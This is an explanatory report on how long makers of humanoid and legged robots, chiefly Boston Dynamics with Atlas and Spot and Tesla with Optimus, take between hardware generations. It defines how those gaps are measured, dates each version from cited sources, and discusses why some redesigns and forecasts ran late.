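# How long humanoid and legged robots take to go from one hardware generation to the next

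## What counts as a new robot generation, and how is the gap measured?

A legged robot moves by stepping instead of rolling. Most now on sale or in development are quadrupeds, which have four legs, or humanoids, which have two legs, two arms and a roughly human shape. Well-known examples are Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas and its quadruped Spot, Tesla's humanoid Optimus, the humanoids of the Californian start-up Figure, and the many two- and four-legged robots of the Chinese firm Unitree. Their makers have replaced them with new hardware at intervals ranging from under a year to eight years. Some of that variation is real, but some arises because people count different things as a new version or measure from different dates.

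### What the body consists of, and why its parts change together

A legged or humanoid robot's *platform* is its body, meaning its structure, motors, sensors, battery and onboard computer. A maker can replace the software many times without changing the platform. Much of the mechanical design depends on the *actuators*, the units that move the joints. An actuator is usually an electric motor with its gears and electronics, though some older robots used hydraulic cylinders. Each independent direction in which a joint can move is a *degree of freedom*, and a humanoid commonly has 20 to 40.

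Legged movement puts heavy loads on actuators. In *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026) note that the ground can push on a running quadruped with up to three times its body weight. Older electric motors spun fast but produced little torque (turning force), so engineers geared them down heavily. Heavy gearing adds friction and inertia, which prevent the joint from giving way when the foot lands. Hydraulics offered more power for their weight, but they leaked, made noise and cost a lot to build and maintain. Many recent designs use wide, flat custom motors with light gearing, which yield under impact and allow precise control of force.

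Suppose an engineer wants to fit a stronger motor at the hip of a finished robot. The first thing to change is the geometry. *BRIDGE* (2026), which describes an 88-centimetre open-source humanoid from Carnegie Mellon University and partners, gives the rule for joints stacked along a limb. The distance δ between the axes of two neighbouring actuators must satisfy

δ ≥ (L₁ + L₂)/2 + c,

where L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the two actuators along the limb and c is the clearance for mounting. In a hip packed to that limit, a motor 10 mm longer pushes the next axis at least 5 mm down the leg. The joints below it move as well, and the designers have to recompute the mass, centre of mass and inertia of every link the change affects. The *BRIDGE* team also retunes the control software for each candidate body before judging it.

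*Allometric Scaling Laws for Bipedal Robots* (2026) reports, based on simulated walking, that the torque a biped needs grows with roughly the fourth power of leg length if the designer scales everything up equally, and closer to the third power if its mass follows the trend among existing bipeds. A robot with legs 10% longer would then need motors with about 33% to 46% more torque.

The electrical system has to suit the motors. The research humanoid in *AGILOped* (2025) has two batteries wired in series, for 52.2 volts, to run its actuators at top speed. More power also means more heat, and *Humanoid Factors* (2026) treats energy, onboard computing and heat as tightly coupled limits, so a designer who eases one tends to run into another. Sometimes the motor is also part of the skeleton. In ARTEMIS, the soccer-playing humanoid in *A Hierarchical, Model-Based System for High-Performance Humanoid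 Soccer* (2025), the actuator housings carry load in the legs.

*Oncilla robot* (2018) describes a chain of this kind in a small research quadruped. The robot's builders started from an earlier robot, Cheetah-cub, and added batteries, sensors, onboard power and an extra degree of freedom in each leg. The weight rose from 1.1 to 5.1 kg. The heavier robot needed a stiffer leg spring, which in turn required a stronger actuator to flex the leg.

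Not every change spreads like this. *Unpleasant surprises in the design of complex products*, a set of case studies in an aerospace and an automotive company, found that a lack of margin between coupled components is one condition that lets changes spread from part to part. A battery bay with room to spare can take a bigger battery without changes to other parts. Legged robots have to carry their own weight on every step, which gives designers a reason to leave little margin.

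### Generations, revisions, added models and new names

Albers, Bursac and Rapp (2016), in *PGE*, measure how new a product is by sorting its subsystems by origin. The maker carries some over from an earlier product, reshapes others while keeping their working principle, and builds the rest on a new principle. The share of new development is the number of reshaped and new-principle subsystems divided by the total. If 14 of a robot's 20 subsystems are reshaped or built on a new principle, its share of new development is 70%.

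Albers and colleagues call any such mixture a new generation, however small the new share. That definition is too broad for timing redesigns. Here, a *hardware generation* means a version of a platform in which the maker has redesigned most of the body, and a *revision* means one in which only a few parts change. The line between them is partly a matter of judgement, because makers rarely publish enough detail for an outsider to count subsystems, and a count would give a bracket the same weight as a knee motor.

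Figure's third robot, Figure 03, is clearly a new generation. Figure says that it redesigned nearly every component and moved from mostly machined parts to *tooled parts*, which are made in moulds or dies and are cheap in quantity but need expensive tools first. The production version of Boston Dynamics' SpotMini, a small electric quadruped, is harder to classify. TechCrunch, reporting from its unveiling in April 2019, listed more reliable components, better protective skins and cameras facing in every direction. Judging by that list, it looks like a revision, though a substantial one. A new hand on an old body is also a revision, even though makers use the word "generation" for single assemblies. Sourcery's *First-Ever Full Tour of Figure's Humanoid HQ* counts five generations of hand at Figure and three of the whole robot.

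A new generation can be a *successor*, which takes over the role of an earlier robot, or an added model, which joins the range beside it. SpotMini began as an addition. Morris (2018) described it as the small relative of an older robot named Spot, which weighed about 160 pounds (73 kg). Boston Dynamics then put the small robot on sale and, as TechRecipe's *Dog-shaped robot spot seen in advertising video* noted, dropped the "Mini". The name Spot has therefore belonged to two quite different robots. Counting names would also make SpotMini and the commercial Spot two generations, although the second is a renamed and revised version of the SpotMini prototype. Counting names can also miss a new version. Robotics & Automation News' *LG to unveil bipedal humanoid robot CLOiD at CES 2027* (2026) reports that the electronics company LG will show a new version of CLOiD, under the same name, that walks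 on two legs.

### Three durations

The *release interval* is the time between the first public showing of one generation and that of the next. Outsiders can measure it, so it often appears in the press. For instance, Martin reports a ten-month gap between Figure's first and second robots in *Figure Unveils Next-Gen Conversational Humanoid Robot With 3x AI Computing*.

*Development time* runs from the start of design work on a generation to either its first working robot or its release. These end points can be many months apart, so a reported development time means little unless the reader knows which one it uses. Brett Adcock, Figure's founder, told Sourcery that Figure 01 walked before the company was a year old, and that period ends at the robot's first steps. *Bring-up* is the stage between the finished drawings and those steps, when a new robot is first assembled, switched on and repaired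 until it works.

The *learning loop* is the time from finding a fault in one generation to releasing a robot designed to avoid it. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes one. During an 11-month deployment of Figure 02 at a BMW car plant, the forearm failed more than any other part. For Figure 03, the engineers removed the circuit board that distributed signals to the wrist, along with its moving cables, and connected each wrist motor's controller directly to the main computer. Figure doesn't say when the forearm failures began, so the length of this loop is unknown.

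People easily confuse these durations. According to Grabien's *"iPhone Moment" Nears For Humanoid Robots*, Adcock said in 2025 that Figure designs a new hardware platform every 12 to 18 months. That frequency could come from one team that takes 12 to 18 months per robot, or from several teams that take three years each and start at different times.

These durations can differ widely. For example, a hypothetical maker starts designing a new generation every 12 months. Each generation reaches *design lock*, when the maker declares the design finished and orders parts, 12 months after its design starts, and is released after 24 months. The maker's releases are therefore 12 months apart, half the time each generation takes to develop.

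| Generation | Design starts | Design lock | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | month 0 | month 12 | month 24 |
| B | month 12 | month 24 | month 36 |
| C | month 24 | month 36 | month 48 |

In this example, each robot takes 24 months to develop, and a new one comes out every 12 months, in the order A, B, C. A customer finds a fault in A in month 27, three months after its release. B's design has been locked since month 24, so B comes out with the same fault. C's design can still be changed, so the fix reaches the public when C comes out in month 48. The learning loop, from finding the fault to releasing the fix, is 21 months.

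The loop is the wait for the next design lock plus the time from lock to release, here 9 + 12 months. This maker's loop can take 12 to 24 months, depending on when the fault turns up. If the maker hired more engineers and started a generation every six months, its release interval would halve, but every redesign would still take 24 months and the loop would still take 12 to 18. Some faults can be fixed in robots already built, with a replacement cable or a software update, so the loop matters for faults in the layout of the body.

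### Which day counts

At least five events can be used to date a generation: the announcement, the first video of the robot walking, design lock, the first delivery to a customer, and the start of volume production. Boston Dynamics showed the production SpotMini in April 2019. The commercial release came on 24 September, as Demaitre (2019) reported that day in *Spot strides onto the market, as Boston Dynamics’ Atlas gets acrobatic*. Buyers in the European Union had to wait until September 2020, according to Boston Dynamics' *Spot now available for purchase in the European Union* (2020). The same robot could therefore be given any of three dates across about 17 months.

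From here on, this report dates each robot generation from the first public showing of working hardware, on video or in front of an audience. Drawings, promises, and mock-ups that cannot move do not count. LG announced its two-legged CLOiD in early December 2026, but the date used will be when LG first shows it working. Where using another event would noticeably change a result, the report also gives that event's date.

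Nearly every robot has a first public showing, and outsiders can check the date. Deliveries and production starts are less useful because many prototypes never reach either, and makers often don't disclose when they locked the design. The drawback of using first showings is that the maker picks the day and may have had the robot running in private for months. This distorts the interval between generations only if the delay differs from one robot to the next. If a maker keeps every robot hidden for four months, both ends of the interval move by four months and its length stays the same. If it hides the first robot for one month and its successor for seven, the interval grows by six months that were not spent on the redesign.

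### Gaps that have not ended

Some of the most informative gaps have no end date yet. Figure showed Figure 03 in October 2025 and was building one an hour by the end of April 2026, according to eWeek's *Figure's Humanoid Robot Factory Just Hit a Major Production Milestone* (2026). Traders Union's *Brett Adcock* reported that the next model, Figure 04, passed its final design review at about that time and that parts began to ship. In November, Koetsier's *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* (2026) reported that the company had built its 1,000th Figure 03 and had fully designed Figure 04. Because the dating rule counts a new generation only once the robot is shown, the interval after Figure 03 was still running then, at 13 months.

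The time since a maker's latest robot is an *open interval* (right-censored, in statistical terms), and its length so far is only a minimum. Leaving open intervals out makes a maker look faster than it is. For example, if a maker replaced its robot after 10 months, again after 14, and has shown nothing new in the 30 months since, its two completed gaps average 12 months, which doesn't reflect its current pace. Counting the 30 months as a completed gap raises the average to 18, which is still too low if the successor is months away. There may also never be a successor, since a company can drop a robot without saying so.

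### What depends on the answer

The gap between generations matters because robot bodies and software may improve at different speeds. A maker can update the software on every robot it has built with a single download, but it has to design, build and test a new knee before anyone can use it. On 8 October 2026, a year after Figure 03 appeared and with no newer body on show, *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) described a new AI system from Figure for carrying learned skills over to unfamiliar homes and objects. If redesign has a *floor*, a shortest development time that no amount of money, staff or computing could reduce, then robot bodies may improve more slowly than the AI that controls them, however good it becomes.

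How much this would matter depends on whether hardware or software is holding robots back. Adcock told Sourcery that hardware had become robust and that the remaining failures were "basically a software issue". If so, slow hardware development matters little for now. But Adcock also said that a robot can learn from videos of people only if its hand has enough degrees of freedom to copy what they do, and a software update can't add joints to a hand.

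Release intervals alone cannot establish the minimum time a redesign takes. They can be shorter than the redesigns themselves when teams work on successive generations in parallel, and longer when a maker lacks the money or customer demand for a new robot. Development times would be better evidence, but makers publish far fewer of them.

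## How long did Boston Dynamics take between versions of Atlas and Spot?

Boston Dynamics has shown five generations of Atlas since 2013, with gaps of 13 months to more than eight years between them. Its quadruped Spot changed form several times between 2015 and 2019, and the company has sold essentially the same body ever since.

| Atlas generation | First shown | Months since the last one | Main change |
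|---|---|---|---|
| Hydraulic, with a tether | 11 July 2013 | – | First version |
| Hydraulic, with a battery | 20 January 2015 | 18 | New from the knees up |
| Smaller hydraulic robot | 23 February 2016 | 13 | About half the weight, 3D-printed legs |
| Electric research robot | April 2024 | 98 | Electric motors instead of hydraulics |
| Electric product version | 5 January 2026 | 21 | Taller, with interchangeable limbs |

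The first four dates are reliable. DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced the first two robots. Engadget's *Boston Dynamics presents the 'next generation' Atlas robot* (2016) dates the third, and Boston Dynamics's own history of Atlas (2026) dates the fourth to April 2024. The fifth date is less certain. Boston Dynamics unveiled the product version on 5 January 2026 at CES, a Las Vegas trade show, but the Atlas that performed live on stage was the earlier prototype (Boston Dynamics, 2026). If the product version first moved in public after that day, the last gap was longer than 21 months.

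### Three hydraulic robots in 31 months

Boston Dynamics built the first Atlas for the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for robots that could help after disasters. Seven teams received identical robots and wrote their own software. According to DARPA (2013), the robot stood 6 feet 2 inches (1.88 m) tall, weighed 330 pounds (150 kg) and had 28 hydraulic joints. It drew power through a tether (DARPA, *Atlas Robot Debuts*).

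In June 2014 DARPA announced that robots in the final would have to work without wires, so Atlas needed a battery. DARPA's *Upgraded Atlas Robot to Go Wireless as the Stakes Are Raised* (2015) describes the resulting robot as 75% new, with only the lower legs and feet carried over. Lighter materials offset most of the weight of a 3.7-kilowatt-hour battery and a new pump, so the robot gained only 15 pounds (7 kg). It also got stronger actuators in the hips, knees and back, electric forearms, repositioned shoulders and an extra degree of freedom in the wrist. DARPA did not explain whether the 75% referred to parts, weight or something else, but replacing everything except the lower legs and feet is enough to count as a new generation.

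The rebuild gives some idea of how fast Boston Dynamics could work to a deadline. The teams first saw the new Atlas in the week of 12 January 2015, about seven months after DARPA announced the no-wires rule. Development may have taken longer than that, because DARPA both set the rules and supplied the robots, so design work could have started before the announcement. The time in the workshop is better documented. Worcester Polytechnic Institute's *Atlas unplugged* (2015) reports that the university sent its Atlas back in November 2014 and received the rebuilt robot on 9 February 2015. Some of those three months may have been waiting time, because Boston Dynamics was upgrading robots for all seven teams.

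The third Atlas weighed about half as much as the second. Ackerman (2016) listed it at 1.75 m and 82 kg, down from 1.9 m and 156 kg. It still had hydraulic joints, but Marc Raibert, the company's founder, said the engineers now 3D-printed the legs with the actuators and hydraulic lines inside the structure. They had also designed their own valves, which were smaller and lighter than the aerospace valves they had used before (Digital Engineering, *Boston Dynamics Robots Include 3D-Printed Components*).

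The 13-month gap before this robot probably understates the work that went into it. Aaron Saunders, then vice president of engineering, told a 2018 conference that Google's purchase of the company in 2013 had given it the chance to redesign Atlas from the ground up. If the design work began soon after the purchase, it took a little over two years and overlapped with the battery rebuild for DARPA. *Evolution of Boston Dynamics Atlas Robot* (Heney, 2018), a summary of Saunders's talk, also describes where the effort went. Hardly anyone sold high-performance valves small enough for a human-sized robot. Saunders called it "a massive challenge" to find a supplier for the printed legs that was willing to finish the inside of a hydraulic cylinder in a material nobody had qualified for that use.

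### Why the electric Atlas took eight years to appear

Boston Dynamics worked with the hydraulic Atlas until April 2024, teaching it to dance, run obstacle courses and carry heavy objects. It is unclear how much the robot's body changed in that time. In 2018 Saunders said it was about 1.5 m tall, a quarter of a metre shorter than at its launch, and gave almost the same weight. The difference in height could mean there was an unannounced revision. But in the same talk he described the first Atlas as 2 m tall and nearly 200 kg, well above DARPA's figures, so his numbers may have been rough. Boston Dynamics' own history of the robot lists no new body between the hydraulic research machine and the electric one.

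The company has not published a start date for the electric robot either. Robert Playter, then the chief executive, told IEEE Spectrum at the robot's launch that the company had been working on it "for a while", in parallel with the hydraulic Atlas (*Boston Dynamics’ Robert Playter on the New Atlas*). He added that the company had not wanted to reveal its plans until it was convinced they could lead to a product. Some of the 98 months were therefore spent developing the electric robot in secret, but outsiders can't tell how many.

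Part of the delay was technical. When the 2016 robot appeared with hydraulic joints, Ackerman inferred that Boston Dynamics did not yet think electric motors could make an 82-kg robot walk. Consistent with this, Playter said that the company first learned with Spot that it could build electric motors light, strong and responsive enough for a legged robot, and that it then designed newer, more compact actuators for Atlas. By 2024 the electric Atlas was stronger than the hydraulic one. It also eliminated the familiar problem of hydraulic leaks. Drives & Controls' *Hydraulic humanoid retires and electric successor is revealed* describes the company's farewell video for the old robot, which shows hydraulic fluid gushing out after several accidents.

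But the company also had little reason to replace the robot for most of those years. Saunders told the 2018 audience that Atlas made no money and was meant to drive innovation inside the company and show people what robots could do. The hydraulic robot still did both well. Boston Dynamics had only about 100 engineers at the time, and over the next few years it turned Spot and then Stretch, a wheeled robot that unloads boxes from trucks, into products.

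Boston Dynamics changed Atlas's purpose when it replaced the hydraulic robot with an electric one. It presented the new robot as a machine for real work and named its main owner, the carmaker Hyundai, as the first test site. Asked why this had taken so long, Playter talked mostly about customers. He said the company had wanted to be sure that a humanoid could handle many tasks and to find out where industry could use it. It had learned to be careful from Spot, which had been "a technology looking for a product".

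Changes of owner may have mattered too. The company passed from Google to the Japanese investor SoftBank and then, in 2021, to Hyundai (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). The 2016 Atlas came a little over two years after Google's purchase, and the electric Atlas about three years after Hyundai's. Saunders credited Google's purchase with making the 2016 redesign possible. The link between Hyundai's purchase and the electric Atlas is plausible but less direct. Hyundai offered factories in which to use the robot, but Playter didn't say that the purchase started the project. Atlas's budget under each owner isn't public, so it is hard to tell how much funding influenced the redesigns.

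Boston Dynamics spent only part of the 98 months redesigning Atlas. It released other new versions after gaps of 13, 18 and 21 months, and each of those redesigns had a sponsor or an owner who wanted new hardware. The change from hydraulic to electric joints was a bigger step than the others, and the new actuators must have taken time to develop. Playter also had an incentive to describe a slow project as a careful one. Even so, the long gap seems to reflect a period when nobody urgently needed a new Atlas, followed by an unknown period of private development.

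### From research robot to product

The second electric robot differs from the first by more than a few improvements, which makes the 21-month gap between them much more meaningful. The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors* lists the research robot, as tested in a Hyundai factory in October 2025, at 1.75 m tall and 90 kg. The product version is 1.9 m tall and can reach up to 2.3 m. The Decoder doesn't give its mass, and Boston Dynamics didn't give it at the launch.

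The larger differences are inside. In a 2026 Boston Dynamics webinar, Chris Thorne, who leads the Atlas hardware team, said that some of the company's older robots had a different actuator for almost every location. The product version uses two types, about ten of one and thirteen of the other. Its left and right arms are the same part, as are its left and right legs, so a factory can keep one spare arm that fits either side. The Decoder reports that a technician can replace any limb in under five minutes. The robot also changes its own batteries, which the designers put on the outside, within its reach. They had considered an internal battery with fast charging, but a whole fleet charging quickly would have drawn too much power, and Hyundai wanted robots that could work around the clock.

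Sharing parts made the design harder to adjust. Aaron Yabroff, the head of industrial design, said in the webinar that making an actuator slightly larger could add four times that amount to the robot's height, because the same unit appears at several joints. Halfway through the project, the team decided to cool the actuators without fans. Each one then needed cooling fins, and the designers debated whether there was room for another couple of millimetres. They also wanted gaps of at least an inch (25 mm) wherever a person's hand might get caught. They achieved this at the knees and elbows by setting the two halves of the limb side by side, which made the robot wider.

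The hands changed on a different schedule from the rest of the body. The electric research robot had a three-fingered gripper with seven degrees of freedom, touch sensors and a camera in the palm, according to an interview with the engineer Karl Price published by Boston Dynamics. Europa Press' *Boston Dynamics muestra la nueva mano de su robot humanoide Atlas* (2026) reported that the company showed a new generation of hand in October 2026, nine months after the product version appeared, that can use tools such as drills and grinders.

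The product version is clearly a new generation, with new proportions, limbs, actuator layout, cooling and battery system. How long it took to design is unknown, because Boston Dynamics hasn't said when the work began. It could have started before the company showed the research robot in April 2024.

The design was still changing in January 2026. The head in the webinar was the company's fifth version of a humanoid head, and James Kuzio, who leads the computing and sensing team, expected a sixth and a seventh before the product shipped. His team could keep working on the head because the robot is modular. Engineers can improve one part while colleagues use the existing robot to develop its behaviour, then fit the new part when it is ready. This produces revisions between generations, and it may also make the gaps between generations longer, because the company can introduce a better head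 without waiting for a new body.

As of early December 2026, Atlas is in its first year of industrial use. *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee, 2026) reports that Hyundai's Georgia training centre for the robot began pilot operations in June and was fully running by September. In November, The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) reported a first trial in a semiconductor factory. Boston Dynamics has so far not shown a successor in the 11 months since the product version.

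### Spot before and after it went on sale

Spot's early history looks much like that of Atlas. Boston Dynamics showed the original hydraulic Spot in February 2015, the smaller electric SpotMini in June 2016, and a SpotMini with a new body shell in November 2017. The production version followed in April 2019. The gaps were 16, 17 and 17 months. The first three dates are less certain than the Atlas dates because they come from general accounts of the company's videos, not from a dated document.

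SpotMini was a full redesign of Spot, since it replaced hydraulics with electric motors and was far smaller. The 2017 robot is harder to judge because its new shell may or may not cover new joints. The 2019 version was probably only a revision.

Playter told PwC that the company started selling Spot in early 2019, with the first 100 robots going to selected customers. The company used these early sales to learn what the robot was good for, because it didn't know which industries would want one. Spot launched publicly that September, but businesses in the United States couldn't order it freely until June 2020, and buyers in the European Union couldn't until three months later.

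Since then the company has mostly changed what Spot carries. It added an arm and a charging dock in 2021, and has developed a series of cameras and other sensor packages for the robot's back. By December 2025, Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025) also covered a licence that lets researchers control individual joints, a subscription for scheduling work around the weather, and AI software for visual inspection. In July 2026 the company fitted Spot with a conveyor belt to try it as a delivery robot (Popa, 2026, *Boston Dynamics is testing Spot as a package delivery robot*). None of these additions needed a new body. Boston Dynamics has probably made smaller changes inside the robot over seven years of production, but no public list shows how many parts a current Spot shares with one from 2019.

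No successor to Spot had appeared by early December 2026. Robocho's specification page, *Boston Dynamics Spot*, lists a single model, which weighs 33.8 kg and carries up to 14 kg. Counting from the production version of April 2019, the gap is 92 months so far. If that version was only a revision of the 2017 prototype, the gap dates from the prototype and is about 109 months, already longer than the gap before the electric Atlas.

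### Do paying customers keep a robot's body the same?

One explanation is that Boston Dynamics wants to protect existing customers by not redesigning Spot. Yabroff described Spot as a modular platform, designed so that customers could mount their own equipment on its back. *How Boston Dynamics is turning robots into a real business* (Estrada, 2026) reports that Amanda McMaster, the chief financial officer, put the price at about $100,000 for the basic robot and up to $300,000 with payloads. At the top price, two-thirds of the money goes on equipment that has to fit Spot's body. A new Spot with different mounting points or a different balance could make some of that equipment useless.

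Safety rules make it harder to change the hardware. Under the terms of sale, European and British customers who buy the arm must assess whether their intended use meets the machinery rules before they put it into service. They might have to do this again if the arm or body were redesigned. Keeping the same body also helps reliability. Thorne said that the only way to make a machine robust is to build a lot of them and find every last problem. Spot had more than 1,500 deployments by April 2024, and the company would lose part of what it learned from them if it changed the body.

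These reasons would make stability sensible, but they aren't evidence that the company chose it. Playter, McMaster and Yabroff have all discussed Spot's design or business without giving compatibility as the reason for keeping the body. The hydraulic Atlas also went eight years without being replaced, even though it had no paying customers.

Stretch is a useful comparison because Boston Dynamics redesigned it even though it already had paying customers. The company had also replaced almost everything between the prototype and the first product. An engineer said in a Boston Dynamics video that the team had revisited every component and ended up with "a brand new machine". In November 2026 the company announced Stretch Gen 2, which has 81% less internal wiring (about 800 metres less) and a battery that lasts two shifts, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Boston Dynamics a conçu Stretch Gen 2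 pour des performances fiables* (2026). By then Stretch robots had worked for more than 100,000 hours. Customers' experience may well have guided the redesign, but having customers may also have slowed it, as Gen 2 came more than five years after the prototype was first shown in 2021. Stretch is also easier to replace than Spot in one respect, because it does one job with its own gripper, so buyers have less of their own equipment attached to it.

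Spot's design may also have lasted so long because its designers were busy with other robots. Price worked on Spot for about three years and then moved to Atlas, where he designed actuators, arms, legs and heads. Yabroff went from Spot to Stretch and Atlas. A company with a limited number of experienced robot designers would probably have them develop a new product before improving one that already sells. That would produce the same release history as a deliberate policy of keeping Spot stable, and the two could easily have reinforced each other.

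Early customers may also speed up changes to a robot's body, because they are still finding out what the robot is for. Thorne expects installations at partner sites to show what Atlas needs more of and what it can do without, and to shape "the next couple of hardware iterations". Customers who have built their routines and equipment around a robot give the maker a reason to stop changing it. Spot's history fits that account. Its first 100 buyers helped the company find a use for the robot, and its body has stayed much the same since inspection became its main job.

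## How far apart are the versions of Tesla's Optimus?

Only one gap between generations of Optimus, the humanoid robot from electric-car maker Tesla, has ended, and it lasted 14 months. The next gap began in December 2023 and had reached almost 36 months by 5 December 2026, when Tesla had still not publicly shown version 3. Tesla was already building Optimus robots on a factory line by then, which makes this gap harder to measure than any of the Atlas gaps.

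| Version | First shown | Gap since the last generation | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | August 2021 | – | No robot |
| First prototypes | September 2022 | – | First generation |
| Gen 2 | December 2023 | 14 months | New generation |
| New hand | Late 2024 | – | Revision |
| Version 2.5 | 2025 | – | Probably a revision |
| Version 3 | Not yet shown | 36 months so far | Probably a new generation |

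### From a costume to Gen 2 and its revisions

In August 2021 Tesla had only a concept for Optimus, which its chief executive, Elon Musk, presented in pictures. In September 2022 Tesla showed two robots. One used actuators bought mostly from other companies and walked in front of the audience. The other used actuators Tesla had designed, and could move its arms but not yet walk. If the engineers began around the time of the 2021 event, they needed about 13 months to get a first robot walking. Tesla hasn't published a start date, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

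Tesla showed Gen 2 in a video in December 2023. According to Tesla, it was 10 kg lighter and had new actuators and sensors, a neck that could move, faster hands and jointed feet. These changes are enough to make it a new generation. The dates so far are reliable because Tesla broadcast both events and published the video itself.

Since then, the public changes have been smaller. Late in 2024 Tesla showed a new hand with 22 degrees of freedom, twice as many as the Gen 2 hand, plus another three in the forearm. The hand's actuators were now all in the forearm. Tesla planned to finish the touch sensors and fine control and lighten the forearm by the end of that year, then fit the hand to every new Optimus, according to The Decoder's *Tesla gives Optimus robot a new hand with improved grip and sensors*.

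Little is public about version 2.5, which appeared in 2025. Tesla seems to have regarded it as an improved Gen 2, judging by the number. If most of its body was new, the current gap would have begun in 2025 and lasted between 11 and 23 months so far.

Version 3 is probably a full redesign. In its January 2026 report, quoted in techyes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings* (2026), Tesla promised "major upgrades from version 2.5, including our latest hand design". heise's *Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus is not productive* reports that Tesla will phase out the older robots once version 3 arrives, and that version 3 is the one meant for series production. How much of the body is new will be clearer once people outside Tesla can examine it.

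### The promised dates for version 3

| When Tesla or Musk spoke | Expected first showing | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | February or March 2026 | Missed |
| January 2026 | First quarter of 2026 | Missed |
| 31 March 2026 | No date | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-year, or nearer to production in late July or August | Missed |
| October 2026 | A video within one or two months | None by 5 December |
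| 3 December 2026 | No date | – |

The October 2025 forecast comes from an earnings call summarised in Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Dolphin Research gives the same two months in its minutes of the call.

On March 31, Musk wrote on X that version 3 was walking but needed finishing touches (Teslarati, *Elon Musk announces disappointing Tesla Optimus update*, 2026). Three weeks later, on Tesla's April earnings call, he said that the robot worked and that only some elements of its appearance remained to be settled. He expected to show it around the middle of the year (Alvarez, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*, 2026).

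As a second reason for waiting, he said in the same call that competitors go through Tesla's videos frame by frame and copy what they can, so it made sense to hold new technology back until it was close to production. When an investor asked for a date, he moved the unveiling closer to the start of production, which he expected in late July or August.

The third explanation came in October. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that parts of the design were still changing, and that Musk said the AI, the electromechanical design and reliability were unsolved. One aim was a robot that wouldn't wear out after a month of use. Musk gave these as reasons for slow production and late deliveries, but they may also help explain why Tesla has not shown the robot.

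The fear of copying is plausible, because Tesla showed Gen 2 when it had no production line, which gave rivals years to use its ideas. But Musk raised copying only after the first-quarter date had passed, so it is a weak explanation for that first miss. It also stopped being a good explanation in October, because Musk's argument justified secrecy only until the robot was close to production, and Tesla was producing it by 21 October. More than six weeks later, Tesla still had not shown the robot publicly.

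The design problems probably account for more of the delay than Musk's remarks in April implied. A robot can walk well enough to show on video while its hands are still unfit for sale, so Optimus could have been working in April and still have been undergoing design changes in October. Software may also be contributing to the delay. The video Musk promised in October is supposed to show Optimus doing tasks that nobody programmed in advance, and he said in the same call that the AI needed more work. If Tesla is waiting until the robot can do such tasks, when it first shows the robot will depend partly on the AI.

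Tesla's other forecasts for Optimus have slipped too. In April 2024 Musk said the robots would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of that year. *Tesla’s humanoid robots are going to arrive a bit later* (Morris, 2024) reports that by July Musk expected low production for Tesla's own use in 2025 and hoped for high production for other companies in 2026. The forecast for outside companies is now a first delivery around the end of 2027, so in the 27 months since July 2024 it has slipped by at least a year and shrunk from high production to first deliveries.

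Tesla did start its first production line before the end of 2026, as it had said in January that it would. It missed Musk's tighter target of late July or August by less than three months.

### The hand that Tesla abandoned

The hand has been the main hardware problem throughout. In mid-2025 Musk said Tesla was struggling to finalise the hand and forearm. By early 2026 he said the company had overcome the hardest problems, including human-level dexterity (Teslarati reports both statements). He estimated that the electromechanical hand was about 60% of the Optimus challenge.

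In April 2026, Tesla patent documents on Optimus's hand became public. They described rolling-contact finger joints, in which two curved surfaces roll against each other instead of turning on a pin. Musk replied to a post about them on X: "We already changed the design. This one didn't actually work" (quoted in Teslarati's *Elon Musk reveals shocking Tesla Optimus patent detail*). Teslarati speculates that the joints may have lacked durability, grip or precision, but Musk didn't say what went wrong or whether any robot shown in public had used the design.

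Patents often appear more than a year after the company files them, so Tesla probably designed this hand in early 2025 or before. Between the filing and April 2026, it built the hand, found that it didn't work and changed the design. These steps are part of a learning loop that is still unfinished, because the robot with the replacement hand has not appeared. The loop's length can't be calculated because Tesla has not said when it found the fault.

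The replacement was still not final by the autumn. On the October call, a Tesla engineer named the hand as one of the hardest parts of the hardware, along with custom gears that still raised reliability concerns. Musk agreed that the hand was the main issue, because fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects but survive constant wear. 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, adds that most of the other electromechanical design was converging. Tesla had already named the hand and the supply chain as its biggest challenges on the October call a year earlier, according to StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025).

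A delay in the hand's design can also delay the rest of the arm. The hand's actuators are in the forearm, so a different finger mechanism may need different actuators, which would change the forearm's size and the weight that the elbow and shoulder have to carry. Tesla could avoid some of this by leaving extra room in the forearm, but in 2024 it planned to make the forearm lighter, which suggests that it had little room to spare.

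### Production before a public showing

Tesla made space for Optimus by closing the Model S and Model X production line in Fremont, California. Musk expected the last cars to leave the line in early May 2026, and he told investors that removing it and starting a new one within four months would be "insanely fast". In July, Tesla was still installing the Optimus line and expected production to start "soon" (*Q2 2026 Update*, 2026). It planned to use the first robots to collect training data and help develop further functions.

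On 21 October Tesla announced that production had begun. *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) quotes the quarterly report, where Tesla called the robots the first humanoids it had built to production quality. Tesla added that it would keep changing the hardware and the manufacturing process. It didn't disclose how many robots it had made.

The number may be small for some time. Most of a line designed for a million robots a year was in place, but Musk said it would take at least a year to reach that rate, about 20,000 a week. Optimus has about 10,000 different parts, and whichever is slowest to arrive or work properly limits the output of the whole line. Tesla can't buy most of them ready-made. In the July call, which AllMind transcribes, the company said no supply chain existed for such a robot, so it had to create one or make the parts itself. 克雷西 (2026), in *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台！马斯克：全球没对手*, gives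 an example from the December shareholder meeting: a million robots would need 14 million harmonic reducers, the compact gear units used in many robot joints, which is about six times what the world now makes in a year.

Unlike a finished car, Optimus will therefore still be in development during production. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy, while its engineers keep working on the hand and the gears. It also plans to put a new chip, the AI5, into the robot around April 2027. The first robots off the line are likely to differ from those customers receive, perhaps by several revisions.

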